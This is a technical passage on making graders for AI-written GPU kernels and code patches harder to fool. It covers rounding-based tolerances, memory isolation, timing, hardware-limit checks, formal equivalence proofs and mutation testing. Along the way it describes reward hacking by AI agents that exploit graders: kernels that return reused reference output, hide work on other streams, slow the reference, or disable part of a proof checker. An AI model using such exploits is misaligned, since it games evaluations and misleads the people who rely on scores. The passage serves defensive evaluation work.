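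Some bugs don't show at all at the tested shape. To compute a softmax, a kernel raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum. Kernels usually process a row in blocks of fixed width and pad any space left over. The padding should be −∞, which adds nothing to the sum. If a kernel uses 0 instead, every padded position adds *e*⁰ = 1. With blocks of four, the results are:

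| Row | Padding | Correct output | Faulty kernel's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | None | 0.25 each | 0.25 each |
| 0, 0, 0 | One position | 0.33 each | 0.25 each |

If the harness tests only rows of four, it will accept this kernel however tight the tolerance is.

### Varying the shapes and values

The padding bug comes from *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026), where a kernel with the bug failed 13 of 30 tests with randomly chosen shapes. It passed all ten tests with only regular shapes and failed six of ten with only awkward ones, such as a row of three. Testing many random sizes would be a poor substitute for testing awkward shapes. In a row of 1,000 zeros padded to 1,024, for example, the bug changes each output by only about 0.00002, which most tolerances would allow. A harness should therefore always include very small sizes and sizes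 just above or below a multiple of the likely block width.

The values of the test inputs matter as much as their shapes. RMSNorm, a common step in language models, divides each number in a row by the row's root mean square. One of Sarkar's faulty kernels leaves out the square root. If a row contains a million numbers from a standard normal distribution, the mean square and its root are both almost exactly 1, so the mistake hardly changes the output. If the harness multiplies those inputs by ten, the faulty kernel's outputs are ten times too small.

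*KernelBench v0.1*, a benchmark update from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, added a tool that draws inputs from several distributions, including heavy-tailed and strictly positive ones. The tasks still use normally distributed inputs by default, so anyone running the benchmark has to turn this protection on.

A wider test can also reject honest work. A kernel written for one shape isn't wrong if the task asked only for that shape, so the instructions should state the range of shapes, values and number formats a kernel must handle. Tests can only sample that range, but a machine-checked proof could cover all of it.

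### Deriving the tolerance from rounding error

A correct kernel can give a slightly different answer from the reference, so a harness can't require the two outputs to be exactly equal. Computers round the result of nearly every floating-point operation, and a fast kernel often adds numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding.

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, calculate how large that difference should be. In a sum of *N* numbers the rounding errors partly cancel, so their total typically grows in proportion to √*N*. They set the absolute tolerance at about

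4ε√*N* · *s*,

where ε is the relative precision of the number format and *s* the scale of the values. For 4,096 numbers of size about 1 in 32-bit format, this gives

4 × (1.2 × 10⁻⁷) × 64 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁵,

which is over 300 times stricter than 0.01. When the two calibrated this test, a correct kernel deviated from the reference by about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and a wrong one by 2.4 × 10⁻³. The formula's tolerance lies well between the two, while a tolerance of 0.01 would accept both.

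A kernel that keeps its running total in fp16, a common 16-bit format about 8,000 times coarser than 32-bit, can be faster but much less accurate. Shah and Shrestha separately test whether kernels with 16-bit inputs keep a 32-bit total.

In a companion paper, Sarkar instead set each tolerance from the errors that correct kernels made in practice. Shah and Shrestha report that this raised the detection of planted bugs from 73.2% to 82.4%. It also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct controls, while the earlier tolerances had rejected none. The method needs kernels known to be correct, which a harness may not have for a new operation. The formula can be used without them, but it fits best where most of the rounding error comes from long sums.

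### Using fresh memory and repeating the run

The memory flaw METR described arises because GPU libraries reuse memory. After a harness discards the reference's result, the library may assign the same memory to the kernel's output without erasing it. A kernel that writes nothing will then pass however tight the tolerance is, because its output is the reference's own answer.

The harness can run the submission before the reference, or fill the output memory with a value that can't be correct. It should also keep the reference's answer in a separate process that the submission can't read.

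Kernels can also misuse memory between calls. Shah and Shrestha found a matrix-multiplication kernel that returned its output in the same memory each time, so a later call could overwrite an earlier result. They attribute its recorded 4.04× speed-up to this reuse. The harness can catch this by keeping the first output, calling the kernel again with different inputs, and checking that the first output hasn't changed. Changing the inputs also stops a kernel from passing by returning its first answer again.

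Another check is to run the kernel several times on the same input and require bit-identical outputs. This exposes kernels that read leftover memory and kernels whose threads interfere with one another. Shah and Shrestha use five runs.

Requiring bit-identical output across runs fails some legitimate kernels, because their threads finish in a different order each time and so round their sums differently. A harness could accept small differences if every run stays within a derived tolerance, but it would then miss faults that cause only small changes. The check also doesn't catch a kernel that gives the same wrong answer every time.

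### Timing the whole computation

The program that launches a GPU kernel continues before the GPU has finished, so a timer that stops too early measures only the launch. A kernel can also put its work on a second stream, or queue of GPU tasks, while the timer tracks only the first. METR excluded 17 solutions that used streams because it couldn't measure their performance, though some may have been legitimate. It is better for the harness to wait until all GPU work has finished, both before starting the timer and before stopping it.

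This works only if the submission can't alter the clock or the code that waits, so both belong in the harness's own process. That process can prepare a new input, start its clock when it hands the input over, and stop it when it has the complete output. The submission can then shorten the measured time only by producing the output sooner. The harness should time the reference the same way, in a process the submission has never touched. Otherwise a submission could raise its score by slowing the reference down, as Zhong and colleagues' test attacker did.

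Passing data between processes adds a delay that would far exceed the runtime of a very short kernel. KernelBench originally had dozens of tasks that ran for only microseconds, where even the overhead of launching a kernel could account for most of the measured time. Version 0.1 enlarged them to take 1 to 15 milliseconds on an H100. One simple task went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Each test now uses more GPU time, but overhead is a much smaller share of the measurement.

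*DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes KernelGYM, a training environment that follows several of these rules. It runs one task at a time on each GPU, starts a new process for each evaluation, and times only kernels that have passed the correctness check. It also records which kernels run, because models sometimes write a kernel and never call it. In the team's tests, about 10% of the code that an earlier kernel-writing model produced for KernelBench's easiest tasks exploited the grader.

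KernelGYM rejects a submission if none of its custom kernels runs, but a submission could still pass by running a pointless kernel and leaving the real work to PyTorch. KernelGYM also caps the speed-up at 3× when it computes the training reward, so a false 100-fold gain counts no more than a genuine threefold one. This limits the damage from exploits that the other checks miss.

### The fastest time the hardware allows

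A harness can also reject some claims with a calculation. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab works through the multiplication of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an H100, with the numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format. Each of the 4,096² outputs needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the total is

2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion operations.

At its peak, the chip can do about 990 trillion such operations a second:

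137 × 10⁹ / (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.00014 seconds, or 0.14 milliseconds.

The chip also has to read both input matrices and write the result, which comes to about 100 megabytes. At 3.35 terabytes a second, this takes at least 0.03 milliseconds. The chip can move data while it calculates, so the minimum time is the longer of the two, about 0.14 milliseconds. Any claim to do this multiplication faster than that is false.

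The calculation takes almost no effort and doesn't require knowing what the exploit is. It assumes perfect use of the chip, so real kernels should be slower, and the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab advises looking more closely at any that come near the limit. But an exploit with a believable time will pass. For example, if a correct kernel takes 0.25 milliseconds, one that takes 0.18 milliseconds by skipping part of the work will not look impossible.

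The limit also has to be based on the work the task requires, which may be less than the reference does. If one of the two matrices is diagonal, each output needs only one multiplication. The work drops from 137 billion operations to 17 million, and moving the data becomes the bottleneck, at about 0.02 milliseconds. If the reference ignores this shortcut and the harness calculates its limit from the reference, it will reject a correct kernel as impossibly fast. The limit also has to account for the allowed number format, since chips do more operations per second at lower precision.

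### A 104-fold speed-up that passed

After noticing an implausible speed, the kernel-optimisation company Wafer found a flaw that its automated checks had missed. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that combined a matrix multiplication, a step that randomly drops values, and a softmax over 16,384 outputs. The kernel ran in 0.020 milliseconds on AMD's MI300X chip, 104.89 times as fast as PyTorch.

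The kernel had requested 256 bytes more fast on-chip memory than the chip has. The installed version of AMD's software allowed this without an error, and the kernel returned garbage. The correct outputs averaged about 0.00006, well below Wafer's tolerance of 0.001, so near-uniform garbage could pass, as the zeros did in the softmax example above.

Calculated the same way as before, the multiplication alone needs about 69 billion operations. AMD rates the chip at about 163 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so the kernel should have taken at least 0.42 milliseconds and was about 20 times too fast. The post says the kernel ran at roughly 1,000 times the chip's peak, which appears to be a mistake. Someone noticed that the number looked wrong, but the kernel passed again when the team re-tested it with the existing checks.

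Those checks already ran each kernel several times to compare running times, but discarded the outputs. Wafer changed them to compare the outputs bit by bit. The garbage varied from run to run, so the faulty kernel now fails. The team also began clearing cached memory between runs, in case leftover data made the garbage look consistent. The new check adds little overhead because it uses the existing runs.

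This repair was sensible but fixed only one of the weaknesses. The post does not mention tightening the tolerance, and a kernel that always returned zeros would pass both the old check and the new one. An automatic hardware-limit check would have rejected the original kernel whatever it returned. A newer version of AMD's software also refuses oversized memory requests, and Wafer planned to use it.

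The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that new exploits keep appearing after it patches known ones, and that the new ones are often harder to detect. It recommends that people inspect high-scoring kernels even when the kernels pass every automatic check. Tools such as KernelGuard can do some of this screening.

### How many accepted kernels are wrong?

Two audits from 2026 tried to measure what the usual check misses. Sarkar's, from June, used 24 kernels, 15 of them correct and nine with a bug he had planted, modeled on mistakes that language models are known to make. He tested every kernel on varied shapes and compared the outputs with a 64-bit reference, so the reference's own rounding was negligible. All nine faulty kernels failed and all 15 correct ones passed. A slightly larger set of kernels got the same verdicts on five types of GPU.

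Because the bugs were planted, the correct verdicts are known. But as Sarkar acknowledges, the audit can't measure how often language models make such mistakes. His claim that the usual check accepts all nine faulty kernels is less convincing. One of them omits a factor of ½ in GELU, a common activation function. For an input of 1, its output is too large by 0.84, but KernelBench's tolerance would allow an error of less than 0.02. The padding bug is much better evidence of a real gap in the check, because it doesn't affect the output at many input shapes.

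Shah and Shrestha's August audit covers 2,638 kernels that GPT-5 wrote for Liu and colleagues. The data don't show which kernels passed the original correctness check, so the audit counts a kernel as accepted if it has a recorded speed-up. This is reasonable because KernelGYM is supposed to time only correct kernels. Shah and Shrestha found at least one violation in 62.1% of the kernels and classified 39.5% as broken regardless of the tolerance chosen.

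Of the 1,043 kernels that make up the 39.5%, 868 failed a test of how they handle NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result) and infinity. The test puts these values into the input and checks that they appear in the output wherever the reference output has them. Without this test, the share falls to 8.7%, or 229 kernels. Over half of those failed because their output varied between runs, which can also happen in legitimate kernels.

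Whether to count the NaN failures depends on how people will use the kernel. During training, a NaN is often a sign that something has gone wrong, and a kernel that replaces it with an ordinary number hides the problem. That is a good reason to require correct NaN handling in a kernel meant to replace a PyTorch operation. But KernelBench's usual inputs contain no NaNs, and a kernel that mishandles them may still be correct on all ordinary data. It would be misleading to cite the 39.5% as the share of kernels that give wrong answers in normal use.

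Some of the other tests are more informative about ordinary errors, although their results depend on a tolerance or on which shapes the kernel should support. The percentages below exclude kernels to which a test did not apply.

| What the test requires | Kernels that failed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NaN and infinity where the reference has them | 868 | 34.2% |
| Correct values on varied and extreme inputs | 608 | 23.6% |
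| Correct results at other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| A 32-bit running total for 16-bit inputs | 352 | 13.8% |
| Rounding error within the derived limit | 351 | 13.7% |
| Identical output on five runs | 126 | 4.9% |

Shah and Shrestha found that their tests rejected 19 kernels they had broken on purpose and accepted seven of their own that they had verified separately. They had used six of those seven to set the tolerances, so only the seventh is an independent check. They also examined by hand 31 kernels that the usual check had accepted and their tests had rejected. They judged 16 to be clearly broken, found that the verdict on 8 depended on the tolerance, and discarded 7 as out of scope. They chose the 31 to cover every type of failure, so these proportions don't estimate an overall error rate, but they do show that a kernel rejected by the stricter tests isn't necessarily broken.

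They also compared their copy of KernelBench's check with the original code, and the two agreed on 98.5% of 1,030 kernels. This shows that the copy represents the usual check fairly, but not that their own verdicts are right. 1,487 kernels passed the copied check but failed their tests, while only 14 failed the copied check but passed their tests. Even with KernelBench's tolerance tightened to 0.0001 for 32-bit outputs, 1,263 kernels still passed its check and failed theirs, so most of the disagreement comes from what the tests examine.

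Shah and Shrestha tested 213 kernels that Sakana's archive marked as correct. All of them failed at least one test, mainly because they were designed to handle only 32-bit numbers. Without the precision tests, 43 kernels (20.2%) still failed, most of them because they did not work at other shapes. Only one gave wrong values on the varied inputs.

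## Proving that a kernel matches its reference

Unlike a test, a proof can show that a kernel gives the right output on every input, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) describes a bug that tests can easily miss. A matrix-multiplication kernel of about 300 lines lacks one barrier, an instruction that makes threads wait for each other, so one thread may overwrite data that another is still reading (a data race). The kernel can pass every test on a given GPU because its threads happen to run in a harmless order there, but nothing guarantees that order elsewhere.

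### Equivalence checking

Equivalence checking means deciding whether two programs give the same output for every valid input. Here, one program is the submitted kernel and the other is the reference. As a toy example, two programs add up the numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

- the first computes ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*;
- the second computes (*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*), so that two threads can share the work.

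A checker can compare two programs symbolically instead of running them on test numbers. Suppose both programs add four numbers but group or order them differently. The checker removes the brackets, sorts the terms and gets *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* for each, so the programs agree for all real numbers. If the second program added *b* twice and left out *d*, a test on four equal numbers would pass, but the checker would get *a* + 2*b* + *c* and reject the program.

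A checker is sound if it never accepts two programs that differ, and without this property it lets exploits through. It is complete if it accepts every pair that agrees, so an incomplete checker rejects some honest work. No checker can be both sound and complete for all possible programs, so each system below restricts the kernels it handles or fails to prove some correct ones.

### Volta

Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, apply the same idea to real kernels. Their checker, Volta, reads PTX, the low-level language that Nvidia's compiler produces from CUDA code:

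1. It runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers, one thread at a time, and reports any data race or deadlock.
2. It collects a formula for every output value.
3. It subtracts the two kernels' formulas from each other and checks whether the difference is zero for all real inputs.

Running one thread at a time is enough because, without a race, every order of threads leads to the same formulas. The team proved this and checked the proof in Agda, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step.

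The third step is difficult for attention, a central operation in language models, because its formulas contain exponentials. Driscoll and colleagues prove that a sum

*p*₁e^(*h*₁) + … + *p*ₘe^(*h*ₘ),

where the *p*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ are polynomials and no two exponents differ only by a constant, is zero everywhere only if every *p*ᵢ is zero. Volta can therefore compare coefficients. A general-purpose solver, Z3, gave up on the three unmasked FlashAttention kernels in the tests, while Volta verified each in under three minutes.

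Volta also verified four kernels that language models had written. Verification took 46 seconds for a convolution and 42 to 53 seconds for each of three matrix multiplications by Claude Code. Volta rejected three of the seven kernels in a well-known Nvidia tutorial because they contained data races. The team picked all these kernels as examples, so the results don't show what share of an agent's kernels Volta could verify.

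Volta only works when the tensor sizes, memory addresses and branches are known in advance. This excludes sorting and top-k selection, where the data determine which branch to take. Volta also doesn't support square roots, so it can't handle RMSNorm.

The tests compared only each kernel's first thread block, the group of threads that computes one tile of the output. This is a more serious weakness for a scoring harness, because a kernel that computes its first block properly and skips work in the others would pass. The full output in the matrix-multiplication tests has 4,096 tiles. Checking them all at two minutes each would take almost six days on one processor thread, although many processors could share the work.

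### ProofWright and proofs in Lean

Language models can also write proofs for a separate program to check. In ProofWright (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2026), models annotate a CUDA kernel with statements about which memory each thread may use. VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, then checks that the threads stay within that memory and don't interfere with each other.

As Zhang and colleagues describe it, ProofWright proves equivalence only for element-wise kernels in which each thread computes one output from the matching input. People also have to prepare the kernels and check the annotations by hand. A language model translates the kernel into the form that the equivalence proof uses, so a mistranslation would produce a proof about a different program.

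*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) replaces that model with fixed translators that convert the PyTorch reference and the CUDA kernel into Lean, another proof assistant. An automatic solver tries to prove the two equivalent, and an agent continues the proof if the solver fails. VerCors checks memory and thread safety separately.

The team tested the system on 30 KernelBench problems, giving each model five valid attempts per problem. The table shows how many problems passed each check.

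| Kernel type | Problems | Equivalence, Opus 5 | Safety, Opus 5 | Both, Opus 5 | Both, GPT-5.6 Terra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Element-wise | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Matrix multiplication | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Matrix multiplication with further steps | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Softmax and norms | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 23 | 22 | 11 |

Opus 5 took about 18 minutes per problem and GPT-5.6 Terra about 28, including kernel writing and failed attempts. No step needed a GPU. The team chose the 30 problems from those the translators could handle, so the success rates apply only to problems of that kind. Each model went through the set once.

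Some failures were not caused by the kernel. In one matrix multiplication, every memory access was within bounds, but VerCors couldn't confirm this until Opus added the buffer sizes to the annotations, leaving the kernel's code unchanged.

### LARK

LARK also has agents write proofs for Lean to check, but it fixes more of the argument before a kernel arrives. People first review a Lean model of the GPU and of each operation a kernel may use. A fixed translator then turns the kernel's text into a Lean program, and the proof has three parts:

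1. No two threads race.
2. A version of the kernel that an agent has divided into segments behaves exactly like the original.
3. The segmented version gives the same output as the PyTorch reference.

The second part makes the third manageable, because the agent can reason about a loop once instead of following every instruction. If the agent divides the kernel incorrectly, the proof of the second part fails.

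Zhang and colleagues tested LARK on 12 single operations in three languages: PTX, CUDA and AMD's HIP. GLM 5.3 proved 10 of the 12 kernels in PTX, 10 in HIP and 9 in CUDA. Two weaker models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, proved only the three element-wise kernels. On five harder PTX kernels that combine several operations, Opus 5.5 succeeded every time and GLM 5.3 once.

GLM 5.3 cost about $73 per successful proof for the single operations in PTX and CUDA. Lean's checks took 6 to 8 minutes per run with Opus 5.5 and 18 to 60 minutes with the smaller models, not counting the time the models spent writing.

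LARK rejected all 42 kernels that the team had deliberately broken. It also rejects correct kernels when it can't prove that they match their references, so this result alone doesn't show that LARK can tell broken kernels from correct ones.

A trial on ten kernels from public libraries was more informative. LARK proved nine and found a data race in the tenth, a softmax kernel. The race was harmless because the kernel discarded the value it read, so no output test would have caught it. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt all ten kernels first, and in nine they changed what the code does. For example, they removed the weight decoding from a kernel built for 4-bit weights. The nine proofs therefore apply to the adapted kernels, not to the libraries' published code.

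### When exact arithmetic hides errors

Volta and LARK treat numbers as exact, so they can approve a kernel whose rounding errors make it useless. For example, a kernel that keeps its running total in fp16 returns 2,048 when it adds up 4,096 ones in sequence, because fp16 cannot represent 2,049 and rounds 2,048 + 1 back to 2,048. With exact numbers, the sum is 4,096 and the proof succeeds.

Overflow causes a similar problem. A simple softmax computes e^*x*, while a stable one first subtracts the largest input. The subtraction cancels out in exact arithmetic, and Driscoll and colleagues use two such versions to show how Volta proves equivalence. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, an input of 89 makes the simple version overflow and return NaN. Volta would still accept an agent's change from the stable version to the simple one.

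Driscoll and colleagues chose real numbers because most GPU optimisations change the order of operations, and therefore the rounding. If the toy programs are run in 32-bit arithmetic with *a* = 10⁸, *b* = 1, *c* = −10⁸ and *d* = 1, the first returns 1, because it loses *b* when adding it to 10⁸. The second returns 2, the correct answer. A sound checker that required identical floating-point results would reject this pair, even though the second program is more accurate. A checker could instead prove a limit on the error, but Driscoll and colleagues argue that worst-case limits for reordered sums are too large to be useful.

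Browne and colleagues require identical results. Their proofs follow 32-bit rounding for basic operations such as addition and multiplication. Lean has no exact model of how a GPU computes an exponential, so they treat the exponential as an unknown function *f*. If the kernel and the reference both apply *f* to the same number, the results match whatever *f* is. This assumes that both use the same implementation, which may not be true if one runs on a CPU and the other on a GPU.

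The method caught differences that would not show up in exact arithmetic. GPT-5.6 Terra once used a faster, approximate exponential, which the system treated as a different function. In all five of its softmax attempts, the model used a maximum operation that drops NaNs, while the reference passes them on. Opus 5 wrote an activation function that returned negative zero where the reference returns positive zero, which would rarely matter in practice.

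This strictness limits how much an agent can optimise. The order of additions in a matrix multiplication is part of the specification, so a kernel that reorders them to run faster generally can't pass. PyTorch's own GPU code may not add in that order either. The whole purpose of a kernel benchmark is speed, but Browne and colleagues weren't trying to produce fast kernels. It makes more sense for a benchmark to combine a proof over exact numbers with numerical tests on a GPU, as LARK does. The tests have to catch the rounding errors, so they still need a carefully chosen tolerance.

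### What the harness still has to trust

A proof is only as reliable as the specification, the translation and the program that checks it. The four systems differ in what they rely on for each.

| System | Specification | Translation of the kernel | Check of the equivalence proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volta | A reference kernel in PTX | Volta's own PTX reader | Volta's equality procedure, which no proof assistant has verified |
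| ProofWright | A model of the PyTorch program | A language model's translation | Rocq, a proof assistant |
| Browne and colleagues | A Lean version of the PyTorch program | A fixed translator that turns parallel code into sequential code | Lean and an automatic solver |
| LARK | A Lean version of the PyTorch program, tested on random inputs | A fixed translator, checked by converting the result back into the original text | Lean |

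The harness also relies on the compiler that turns the kernel into machine code. Proofs about PTX depend on less of this translation than proofs about CUDA, but Nvidia's software still translates PTX for the chip. LARK's model of the GPU could be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues compared each operation with real hardware and found that they had defined one instruction as e^*x* when it computes 2^*x*.

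The specification must also describe a worthwhile task. One task that inflated a result of Lange and colleagues applied softmax to a single number, which always gives 1. A kernel that skips the computation and returns 1 matches that reference, so the exploit could be proved correct.

The agent must not control what the proof has to show. In Browne and colleagues' system, the agent writes the conditions under which VerCors checks safety. It is instructed to use the weakest reasonable conditions, but nothing enforces this, so it could get a safety proof that holds only in unrealistically easy cases. LARK generates its theorem from the task's list of inputs and outputs, and a general proof shows that the theorem's conditions can be met. The harness should also run the proof checker with its own settings, because agents have passed a theorem-proving task by switching off part of the checker.

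The model behind a LARK proof gives each kernel unlimited memory, so a proved kernel may still write outside the memory the harness assigned to it. The harness therefore needs to isolate even kernels with a valid proof.

### Speed and the search for faster kernels

None of these proofs covers speed. They compare outputs, so a kernel that waits a second before returning the right answer is still equivalent to its reference. The harness has to measure running time separately, and it should compile the proved code itself so that it times the program that was proved.

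Kernels can be both proved and fast. On an H100, the PTX kernels in the LARK study beat PyTorch's compiler on 14 of 17 tasks, although two of the 17 had no proof. But LARK doesn't support bf16, 8-bit formats, atomic operations or the asynchronous instructions that Nvidia's fastest code uses. Nvidia's library, which uses such instructions, ran one batched matrix multiplication 1.3 times as fast as the PTX kernel. A harness that accepted only LARK-proved kernels would exclude much of the code that people want to optimise.

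Volta and LARK also work with fixed tensor sizes, so their proofs cover every input value but not every shape. Any held-out shape needs a further proof or a test.

How much proofs slow the search depends on when the harness requires them. At $73 each, proving all 200 candidates in a search would cost about $14,600. Proving only the candidates that beat all earlier ones would cost about $440 if there were six, as in a typical run of Oved and colleagues' scheduling search. Volta is fast enough to use more often, at least for one thread block.

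Failed proofs are harder to deal with, because they may reflect the prover's limits more than a fault in the kernel. GLM 5.3 proved a matrix-vector multiplication correct in PTX but not in CUDA, although Zhang and colleagues found nothing wrong with the CUDA version. Scoring such a kernel as wrong would push the search towards code that is easy to prove. It is better to score it on its test results and mark it as unproved, at least until provers fail on fewer correct kernels.

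## Testing the tests that grade AI-written code

Proofs cover only a narrow range of kernels, so tests still grade most of the code that agents write. If those tests are weak, wrong submissions pass even when the harness isolates the grader perfectly. SWE-bench, for example, uses tests that developers wrote to check their own bug fixes, not every fix an agent might attempt.

### What coverage leaves out

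The usual measure of a test suite is coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Low coverage is a clear warning, because a test can't catch a bug in a line it never runs. But a line counts as covered even if no test checks its result, so high coverage shows much less, and someone could delete every check from a suite without changing its coverage.

Take a function that limits a number to the range from 0 to 1:

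```
clip(x):
    if x < 0: return 0
    if x > 1: return 1
    return x
```

Suppose clip's test suite has three tests, which require clip(−3) to be 0, clip(0.5) to be 0.5 and clip(5) to be positive. Together they run every line, so coverage is 100%. But if a bug made clip(5) return 5, all three would still pass.

### The mutation score

Mutation testing measures whether a suite would notice such bugs. A tool makes many copies of a working program and plants one small bug in each. It then runs the suite on every copy, or mutant, and counts the mutant as detected if at least one test fails. Some mutants turn out to behave exactly like the original, so no test could detect them, and the formula leaves these equivalent mutants out:

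mutation score = detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

For clip, eight mutants alter each limit. Four swap the comparison sign for another (<, ≤, >, ≥ or =), two move the threshold up or down by 1, and two change the returned value by 1. Four more mutants replace the final *x* with |*x*|, −*x*, *x* + 1 or 1 − *x*.

| Part of the function | Mutants | Equivalent | Detected | Missed |
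| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower limit | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Upper limit | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Last line | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 3 | 12 | 5 |

The score is 12/(20 − 3), or 71%. Changing *x* < 0 to *x* ≤ 0 gives an equivalent mutant, because clip(0) is 0 either way. Returning 1 − *x* is a real bug, but the suite misses it because 0.5 is the only number that 1 − *x* leaves unchanged.

Three better-chosen tests detect all 17 real bugs. They require clip(−0.5) to be 0, clip(0.3) to be 0.3 and clip(1.5) to be 1. Their coverage is also 100%, so coverage can't distinguish the two suites.

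*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) planted bugs in the reference fixes of SWE-bench Verified and examined 77 tasks whose tests had missed at least one. Only 15 of these tasks had as their main gap a path through the fix that the tests never ran, which a coverage report could have revealed. In 43, the tests tried too few inputs, and in 13 they checked the result too loosely. In the other six, the tests didn't recreate the necessary conditions in the surrounding system.

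### Equivalent mutants and unrealistic bugs

No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike, so someone has to judge many mutants individually. If the reviewer of clip had missed the three equivalent mutants, even a perfect suite would have scored only 85%. A team trying to reach 100% might then write tests for arbitrary details of the reference implementation, and those tests would reject honest work.

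Language models now write many of the mutants, and a larger share of theirs are equivalent to the original code. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper et al., 2025) found that 25% of its model's mutants were trivially equivalent, while rule-based tools typically produce 10 to 15% equivalent mutants of any kind. The same model, when used to detect equivalent mutants, found only 47% of them, and 79% of those it labelled equivalent really were. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 96% and 95%.

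A model's description of its own mutant isn't reliable either. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report on a model that said it had planted a bug in a plotting library when it had only left out a comment. They had three models vote on whether each mutant was equivalent to the original code, and the result matched human labels on 98 of 100 mutants.

Planted bugs may also differ from the mistakes agents make. Rule-based tools plant bugs by making small edits, such as turning > into ≥. Yu and colleagues examined 100 agent patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests but failed stronger ones. Of these, 47 used the wrong logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem, while only six mishandled boundaries and one had an off-by-one error.

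Model-written mutants can be closer to such mistakes. In Li and colleagues' study, at least one model-written mutant exposed a gap by passing the existing tests in 76% of the 500 tasks, compared with 10% for rule-based mutants. But the model could read the tests and was told to write mutants likely to pass them, so the 76% shows how many suites have a gap that someone can find, not how often agents' patches pass because of one.

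Exploits differ even more from most mutants, which are nearly correct solutions. An exploit may not attempt the task at all, so a test suite with a perfect mutation score could still accept a submission that forges the test report.

### Accepted patches that fail stronger tests

Researchers can measure the effect of weak tests more directly by adding tests and re-running solutions that had already passed. *EvalPlus* (2023) did this for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. It gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests and reported that pass rates fell by 15 to 20%. The models of that time are now out of date, but the study showed that a popular benchmark could overstate results because it had too few tests.

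*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined the tests in SWE-bench. It used GPT-4o to write new tests and flagged any task where an agent's patch and the reference fix gave different results. Two of the researchers then reviewed the flagged cases. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data, but the original test only covered data missing from both inputs. One agent's patch passed that test but crashed when data were missing from only one input.

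The team found 36 tasks with inadequate tests across two versions of the benchmark, and 345 patches that the harness had wrongly passed. New tests caught 262 of these patches. The researchers found the rest by repairing the program that reads test results from the log. That program had confused messages with test names in over half of all tasks, so the harness could fail to count even a good test.

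Two 2026 studies re-tested patches from leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. PROBE, Li and colleagues' tool, writes a test for each gap that a mutant exposes. It keeps the test only if three things hold:

- the reference fix passes;
- at least one mutant that passed the old tests fails;
- rewritten versions of the reference that behave identically, for instance with renamed variables, also pass.

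A language model also screens out tests that seem tied to the reference's implementation. These robustness checks removed 23% of the candidate tests. The remaining 1,014 tests lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points and rejected 329 of about 3,850 previously accepted patches. The team inspected 66 of the rejections and found only one ambiguous case.

SWE-ABS rejected many more previously accepted patches, 2,184 of 11,041 (19.8%). This cut the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place. The tool first asks a model for extra tests, then adds tests for lines that haven't run, and finally adds tests for mutants that still pass. The table shows how many of the 500 tasks had at least one accepted patch that failed after each stage.

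| Tests added so far | Tasks affected | Average drop in agents' scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra tests from a model | 190 | 10.3 points |
| Tests for lines that had not run | 198 | 11.3 points |
| Tests for missed mutants | 251 | 14.6 points |

Mutants helped much more than coverage did, but the first batch of extra tests did most of the work.

The 19.8% rejection rate may be too high. One of the tests behind it checks whether a database password still works if it isn't text, and 25 patches failed because they didn't convert it. The issue had asked only for a change in how the program passes the password to another program, so it is debatable whether those patches were wrong. Yu and colleagues also found by hand that their tests were too strict in 53 tasks, and corrected those tests. Leaving those tasks out lowers the rate to 15.2%.

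Even a strengthened test suite can miss a lot, so a patch that passes one could easily fail another. When Li and colleagues ran UTBoost on the same ten agents, it rejected 129 patches, but only 14 of these were among PROBE's 329.

### Mutation testing at Meta

Meta has used language models this way on its own software. Its tool ACH, which Foster and colleagues describe, starts from a concern such as an earlier privacy fault. A model inserts similar faults into existing code, and the tool discards any that the current tests catch. The model then writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version.

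In late 2024, the team applied ACH to 10,795 pieces of code from products such as WhatsApp and Instagram. The tool kept 4,660 mutants that it judged to be real faults and produced 571 tests from them. Keeping only the tests that raised line coverage would have meant discarding 277 of the 571, almost half.

Meta's engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed and judged 36% to be relevant to privacy. They often found the others useful for checking unusual cases. The acceptance rate doesn't measure how many real faults the tests later caught.

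Meta's job was also easier than building a harness. Its tests protect existing code, so they only have to accept that code, while a grader has to accept every correct solution, including ones that look nothing like the reference.

### Tests that reject correct work

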